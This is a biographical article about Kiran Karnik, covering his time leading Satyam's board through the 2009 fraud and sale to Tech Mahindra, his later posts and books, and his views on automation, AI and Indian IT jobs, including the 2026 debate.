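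Karnik had also worked with Raju at NASSCOM, where he was president when Raju became chairman in 2006. Business Standard's *Kiran Karnik* quotes him predicting that Raju would bring "even greater levels of sagacity and maturity". On the day he joined Satyam's board, Karnik called the fraud an isolated aberration in a brilliant industry, but he also said he knew only what was public, so he could hardly have known yet whether it was isolated.

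There is no sign that any of this led him to favour Raju. Government agencies, not the board, ran the criminal investigation. Karnik told D'Monte in *Satyam's top 20 clients are delighted* that the board had strong legal opinion against Raju's claim on Satyam, since a man who admits to fraud cannot profit from it. Still, the public never got a full answer about the institute, which the government could easily have given.

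### Salaries, clients and accounts

At the board's first meeting on 12 January, Parekh identified the payroll as its immediate problem. According to CIO's *Satyam appointing new accounting firm to restate accounts*, he said borrowing would be hard because neither the banks nor the directors would know the real figures until accountants had restated the books. The next day Satyam's auditors, Price Waterhouse, withdrew their assurance that the old accounts were reliable.

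According to domain-b's *Satyam turns the corner under new management* (2010), the directors asked clients to pay early. They also borrowed against land, which lenders could value without trusting Satyam's books. By 5 February they had approval for loans of 6 billion rupees (600 crore, or about $130 million), secured on Satyam's two Hyderabad campuses, which the board valued at 15 to 17 billion rupees. Parekh said in Business Standard's *'Satyam is a very valuable company'* that the money came from two public sector banks. The government owned these banks, but the loans were well secured and were not a bailout.

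On the same day, the board appointed A. S. Murty, who had worked at Satyam for 15 years, as the company's chief executive. Reporters asked why it had chosen an insider after the fraud. In Business Standard's *Murty best person to head Satyam*, Karnik answered that Murty knew the customers and employees. Raju had listed Murty in his letter among the executives who were unaware of the real accounts. The board also appointed two retired executives as advisers, Homi Khusrokhan for management and Partho Datta for finance. They and the Boston Consulting Group worked without pay.

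Karnik's clearest personal contribution was his work with clients. He told D'Monte in April that he had spoken to each of the top 20 himself and that they were delighted with the buyer. Only one, in the car industry, saw a possible conflict, because the buyer's group also makes vehicles. Karnik had reason to give a positive account, and other figures are less favourable. By mid-April Satyam had lost contracts from 46 customers to rivals, although it had also gained new customers. Business Standard later reported that the number of customers had fallen from about 650 to about 350, including 44 new ones. The board kept enough of the business to sell, but many smaller clients must have left during or after its tenure.

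Reconstructing the accounts took much longer than the sale. Deloitte and KPMG worked backwards from 2008–09 through five or six years of records. Investigators went through more than 2 million emails and 200 bank accounts, and found about 7,500 inflated invoices marked with an "S". They calculated that the fraud had overstated income and profit by 65 billion rupees (6,500 crore). Satyam did not file audited results for 2008–09 and 2009–10 until September 2010, and in April 2011 it had still not restated its earlier accounts in the United States.

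### The auction

The board therefore had to sell a company whose accounts nobody could vouch for. Venturbay's *Public Announcement to the Shareholders of Satyam Computer Services Limited*, the winning bidder's offer document, describes how the board did this. On 19 February the Company Law Board allowed Satyam to issue new shares to an investor without shareholders' consent. SEBI then waived its minimum price, which is normally based on past market prices. Satyam's past prices rested on false accounts, so a minimum based on them would have been of little use.

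The auction opened on 9 March. The winner would:

1. buy new shares amounting to 31% of the enlarged company;
2. offer to buy another 20% from existing shareholders at the same price;
3. if too few of them sold, have the option of buying more new shares, up to a total of 51%.

The money paid for new shares went to Satyam, which needed it, rather than to people leaving the company. The board assessed bidders first on technical grounds and then on price. It also consulted S. P. Bharucha, a former Chief Justice of India.

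On 13 April Tech Mahindra, a joint venture between the Mahindra group and British Telecom, won the bidding for Satyam through its subsidiary Venturbay, offering 58 rupees a share. The engineering company Larsen & Toubro bid 45.90 and the American investor Wilbur Ross bid 20, according to Business Standard's *Tech Mahindra snaps up Satyam*. The bidding was over in three hours. Brokers Report (2009) reproduces a company statement that the board could declare a winner because no other bid reached 90% of the highest. The Company Law Board approved the sale on 16 April.

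Parekh was also a director of Mahindra & Mahindra, the buyer's parent. He stayed out of the technical evaluation, after which the highest bid won, so there was little room for favouritism. The bidders' access to confidential data was more awkward, because shareholders had not seen it. Parekh said the new owner would decide whether to publish it, so shareholders had to judge an offer for their shares knowing less than the company making it.

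Karnik said he was happy with the price because an active market had taken account of everything objectively. The three bids ranged from 20 to 58 rupees, which suggests that the bidders were partly guessing. But Tech Mahindra's bid of 58 rupees was 19% above that day's closing share price, and some analysts thought the company had paid too much.

### Employees and shareholders

Manoharan put Satyam's workforce at 51,000 when the board took over and 48,000 at the end of March. The board had kept paying salaries, but it did little to protect jobs after the sale. Tech Mahindra could not sell its Satyam shares for three years or Satyam's main assets for two, but it could dismiss any staff except 100 listed people, who were protected for a year. Karnik hinted to D'Monte that Satyam had 4,000 to 5,000 people too many. He suggested that Tech Mahindra could lay them off, find more work for them,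 or ask everyone to take a 10% pay cut, but left the choice to the company.

Most of the shareholders' loss came before the board existed. Satyam's shares opened at 188 rupees on the day of Raju's confession and closed at 38.40. (Business Standard gave the price "when the scam broke" as 542 rupees, which does not match the figures given to parliament.) The later sale price of 58 rupees was above that day's close but less than a third of the opening price. American institutions lost more than $450 million on the New York shares. The Washington Times (2011) reported that Satyam had agreed to pay the SEC a $10 million penalty, so the remaining shareholders bore part of the penalty for a fraud that had harmed them.

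Tech Mahindra offered existing shareholders 58 rupees a share for 199 million shares, but they sold only 420,915, about 0.2% of that number, Venturbay announced in July. Tech Mahindra bought new shares instead, which raised its stake to about 42% and the total paid into Satyam to about 29 billion rupees (2,900 crore). Satyam got far more money than the first stage alone would have brought, but the existing shareholders' portion shrank to about 58%.

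In its annual report for 2009–10, the company, by then called Mahindra Satyam, said it might not have survived without the nominated board. The claim is credible given how little cash the company had in January 2009, though the new owners had reason to speak well of the board that had sold them the company.

Karnik told D'Monte in April 2009 that the job was "pretty much over" and that the government should fully hand over the company as soon as possible, but the Company Law Board wanted the directors to stay. When Tech Mahindra, the buyer, installed its own chief executive that summer, Karnik was still chairman. The board then had ten directors, four of them from Tech Mahindra. He had left the board by April 2010, according to NDTV's *Improvement in Satyam's detailed financials* (2010). He had said he wanted no more full-time jobs, only time to read, see friends and family, and work with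 non-profit organisations.

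## Books, columns and the turn to writing about AI

After Satyam, Karnik took no more full-time jobs. He sat on boards and government committees, mostly concerned with technology, education or charity, and published four books between 2012 and 2021. AI comes up in the last two and in at least one later magazine column, but it is a small part of his writing, and he usually treats it as one kind of automation among several.

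### Public roles after 2008

Karnik was a director of the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, from 2011 to 2015 and later chaired its technology subsidiary, Reserve Bank IT, according to TechEmerge, a programme that brings new technology to developing countries. He was already a member of the Prime Minister's Scientific Advisory Council and the National Innovation Council when he joined the bank's board. The government had set up the innovation council to find strategies for "inclusive innovation" and prepare a roadmap for 2010 to 2020, according to the Mashelkar Foundation. Karnik also became chair of the Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology in Delhi (IIIT-Delhi), a university specialising in computing.

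Outside technology, he chaired the charity Oxfam India from 2004 to 2019 and was president of the India Habitat Centre, a cultural and conference centre in Delhi, from 2006 to 2018.

It is less clear which posts Karnik still holds. TechEmerge and the Mashelkar Foundation both list three as current: IIIT-Delhi, Reserve Bank IT and HelpAge India, a charity for older people. Both profiles are undated, but they mention the end of his time at Oxfam, so they were written in 2019 or later. The magazine BW Businessworld also calls him chair of IIIT-Delhi, above a list of columns that includes one on the economy since the pandemic. IIIT-Delhi is therefore the best supported of the three, though he may no longer be there in late 2026. The business site Founding Fuel describes him as a current member of the Scientific Advisory Council, but the other profiles put his committee work in the past, so this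 one is probably out of date.

### Four books, and one that is probably not his

*The Coalition of Competitors* (HarperCollins, 2012) is a history of NASSCOM and the Indian IT industry. Its main idea is that companies competing for clients and staff could still gain by working together, a case Karnik had also made in his last interview as NASSCOM's president. Because he had run the association, he was well placed to know how its members reached agreement, but less well placed to judge how much their agreement mattered.

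*Crooked Minds: Creating an Innovative Society* followed in 2017, from Rupa Publications. Founding Fuel ran an extract on "grand challenges", public competitions in which a sponsor sets a problem and offers a prize for solving it. Karnik recommends them for social as well as technical problems. They appeal to governments because the sponsor pays only for success. But competitors bear the cost of failed attempts, so without other funding, prizes favour competitors who can afford the loss.

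A speaker profile from Entrepreneur India also credits Karnik with *The Satyam Saga*. No other profile of him lists the book, including those from TechEmerge and his publisher, Rupa Publications. He may have contributed to it, as he has to other people's books, but he most likely did not write it.

Karnik's *Evolution: Decoding India's Disruptive Tech Story* (styled *eVolution* on the cover) came out on 20 December 2018. It surveys how technology has changed health, education, finance and government in India, and the problems it has brought, including surveillance, cyberattacks and unemployment. Ashok Ogra, an adviser to an Indian education society, reviewed the book during the pandemic in *India's Emerging Future and Disruptive Innovations*. According to Ogra, Karnik was convinced that technology was the only way to improve India's social indicators. Karnik wrote, for example, that most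 of the new health devices, including cheap portable scanners and heart monitors, are simple enough for patients or untrained carers to use, and he saw telemedicine as at least a stopgap for rural people whom health services do not reach.

Karnik was more guarded about politics. He suggested that the effect of technology might depend on its surroundings, deepening divisions in a climate of "ultra-nationalism" and improving understanding in a calmer one. Ogra asked whether technology then only strengthened whatever tendency was already dominant. Karnik said it was too early to tell without more data, and Ogra did not fault him for not discussing the question more fully. Karnik had some relevant experience from SITE, whose effects had also depended on local conditions.

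*Decisive Decade* (Karnik, 2021), the most political of the four, covers nine areas that Karnik expected to shape India by 2030, from democracy and security to jobs and technology. He bases his case for calling the 2020s decisive on a history of the previous twenty years. India's economy grew by an average of 7.36% a year from 2003 to 2010, and then, from about 2012, "things started going downhill". In a published extract, *The 2020s will decide if India will be a gazelle or a hippo*, Karnik blames corruption scandals that paralysed the government, retrospective taxes, the sudden withdrawal of most banknotes in 2016 and growing hostility between religious communities. Border clashes with China and the pandemic made matters worse in 2020. He thought India could still recover, and described the choice as whether the country would by 2030 be a gazelle, which is fast and likeable, or a hippopotamus,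 which is large, slow and aggressive.

Some of his forecasts were specific enough to check. *India at the crossroads*, Millennium Post's review of the book, highlights his "bold assertion" that India would have no direct military confrontation with a neighbour by 2030. India and Pakistan exchanged air and missile strikes in May 2025, so that forecast was wrong unless he meant only the situation in 2030 itself. He expected terrorism, including cyberattacks, to be India's main security concern by 2030.

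### Automation and AI in the books

In the published extracts and reviews, Karnik first discusses AI in the introduction to his 2018 book, *Evolution*. He lists AI and machine learning with biology and 3D printing as causes of a "fourth industrial revolution", and thinks its effects on society may be more profound than those on industry. He says the fear that machines may "not only displace, but dominate man" is no longer wild science fiction, and his evidence is the standing of the people who share it: the physicist Stephen Hawking, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX.

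That argument is thin. It shows that the fear was respectable, but not how a machine might come to dominate anyone or how likely this is. Karnik seems to have seen this weakness, because he immediately adds that the threat to the species is so far "only in the realm of conjecture" and moves on to changes that have already happened.

Ogra reports that the last chapter names two threats to humanity's future, nuclear war and climate change. AI is no longer on the list. Karnik blames both threats on human short-sightedness and argues that people, not technology, must be held responsible, because the control button is still in human hands. This argument works well enough for bombs and carbon emissions, but it does not cover the machines in his introduction, where the worry was that people might lose control of them. In *Decisive Decade* Karnik names the same two dangers, again without AI, and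 says he expects people to be wise enough to avoid them.

His comments on work are more useful. The fullest are in *Education needs a new direction to meet the emerging needs* (Karnik, 2021), an extract from *Decisive Decade* that he seems to have written in the autumn of 2020. He says robotics and automation have already made some skills, such as stenography, unnecessary. He predicts that many more "will face extinction", and his examples are people who write and test computer code.

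Karnik wrote this about two years before ChatGPT appeared, and he had spent six years promoting an industry that employed very large numbers of such people. But he makes the remark only in brackets and does not say how many jobs would go, how soon, or what kind of software would do the work, so it is hard to judge whether the prediction was right.

Karnik still expected the excitement of rapid progress in technology and biology to sustain or perhaps increase demand for science and engineering courses. Sophisticated new equipment would also need highly skilled people to operate, repair and replace it. Carpenters, electricians, plumbers and masons would be needed about as much as before. He also expected more work in the arts, as richer customers spent more on entertainment and technology companies hired people who understood human behaviour.

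Karnik doesn't estimate how many of these jobs there would be, so it is unclear whether they would make up for the ones lost. A company may need far fewer people to maintain an automated system than it once employed to do the work by hand. Karnik recommended continuous retraining for workers at risk, who in 2021 included Indians, as he had for Americans during the offshoring dispute.

Karnik also predicted a reaction against automation. He writes that even people who admit an automated telephone menu is efficient still want a person at the other end, and that they will want this more as they deal with more machines. Companies might let callers choose between a human and a machine, or use AI chatbots that talk in a way "almost indistinguishable from human", which he thought could combine a machine's advantages with a person's warmth. In India, giving callers the choice would keep some call-centre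 workers employed, while the chatbots could replace most of them. Karnik doesn't mention these jobs here, though he had defended them when he was at NASSCOM.

Karnik's views on schools became more cautious between the two books. In 2018, according to Ogra, he expected education to move from the traditional bond between teacher and pupil towards companies such as Byju's, an online tutoring business that entered insolvency proceedings in 2024. He also imagined, without recommending it, a brain implant that would supply existing knowledge on a subject and keep learning with the help of AI. In 2021 he proposed something much more modest: software would choose the material and analyse pupils' results in the background while a human teacher stood in front of the class. SITE's teacher training had divided the work in a similar way.

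The pandemic is the most likely reason for the change, though Karnik does not say so. He cites a survey in which only 15% of people in rural areas had internet access and 4% had computers, compared with 42% and 23% in cities. Online teaching could therefore widen the gap between rich and poor pupils, and he saw no quick solution.

Karnik predicts the most automation in the book's chapter on security. According to Millennium Post, he first describes an infantryman with enhanced sight, hearing and armour, then says that the infantry of the future will consist entirely of robots. War might come to resemble a video game, though people would really die. More generally, he advised India to buy foreign companies that had already developed the technology it needed, since their experts would come with them.

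### The columns

Karnik has written for national newspapers, including The Economic Times, and more recently for magazines. Most of his BW Businessworld columns are light satire. He has made fun of inflated job titles, retired officials who can't stop talking, and the way American customs officers create a business opportunity for people who forge receipts for fake designer goods.

One of them, "Wrong-side Driving", which Karnik published after the pandemic, concerns AI. According to its standfirst, AI, automation and robots are all "bound by training, rules and algorithms", and metaphorical driving on the wrong side of the road "may yet be a saviour". In other words, people may remain useful because they break rules. The idea fits the title of *Crooked Minds*, and it is more hopeful about human work than the remark about programmers in *Decisive Decade*. An editor may have written the standfirst,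 though, so it is only a rough guide to what Karnik thinks.

The claim conflates two kinds of machine. An ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote, but a modern AI model learns its behaviour from examples and can produce answers that its makers neither wrote nor expected. Human unpredictability will save people's jobs only if it is valuable in some way that a model's is not.

A second column, "Earth has a new species", may go further. In the opening, which appears on the magazine Civil Society's author page, *Kiran Karnik*, he mentions the 300,000 years of human existence and writes that evolution has "so far been biological and slow". The title and the words "so far" suggest that the new species is a machine. If so, Karnik now takes more seriously what he called conjecture in 2018. But the opening does not mention AI, and the new species could equally be a human altered by gene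 editing or implants, which he also discussed in *Evolution*.

In *Decisive Decade*, Karnik explained that writing about the future was useful because it provoked debate about where India ought to be in 2030 as well as where it was likely to be. The closest he comes to explaining why he writes about AI in particular is his reference to Hawking, Wozniak and Musk. In his published passages on automation, he does not link his interest in AI to his years at NASSCOM, though those years may also have drawn him to the subject, since automation threatened the work its members sold.

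### The 2026 dispute over Indian IT jobs

By 2026 the future of Indian programmers was being publicly debated. At the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the investor Vinod Khosla said that IT services and BPO roles could vanish within five years, according to DQIndia's *Ashok Soota rebuts Vinod Khosla’s claim on IT services and BPO roles* (2026). Soota, who founded the IT company Happiest Minds, disagreed. Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of Infosys, also disagreed, and in October he called such fears "hogwash" and "disaster marketing to suit the interests of large capital". Rediff's *Nandan Nilekani* (2026) gives his reasons: companies must rebuild the way they work before AI is of much use to them, they need help with this, and new technologies take years to spread. A passage from The Economist, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Some more slow take-off, driven by start-ups* (2026), gives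 him some support. In it, executives said that AI struggled with old, badly documented systems, and that clients often ended up hiring as many outsourced coders as before. But in August The Economist's *India’s IT sector is surviving artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that although the industry, which has about six million workers, was surviving, AI was making life harder for many graduates.

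Khosla invests in technology companies, and Soota and Nilekani founded IT services firms, so each had a stake in his own forecast. Karnik had left the industry's payroll long before, though as chair of a computing university, he also had reason to hope that graduates would be in demand. His 2021 prediction was about people who write and test code, while Nilekani was discussing demand for companies like Infosys. Both could be right, because an IT company can win more business from AI and still hire fewer beginners. The executives' report that clients were hiring as many coders as before is better evidence against Karnik, at least on the speed of the change.

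The difficulty graduates face also shows a weakness of retraining as a remedy. A foreword to *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025), which the government's policy institute, NITI Aayog, produced with NASSCOM and the consultancy BCG, sets out the hopeful view that people who know how to use AI will fill the jobs and that new kinds of work will appear. This is close to Karnik's own advice to keep updating one's skills. It suits a programmer whose employer will pay for courses, but a graduate who can't get a first job has to learn the new skills without a job or an employer's support.
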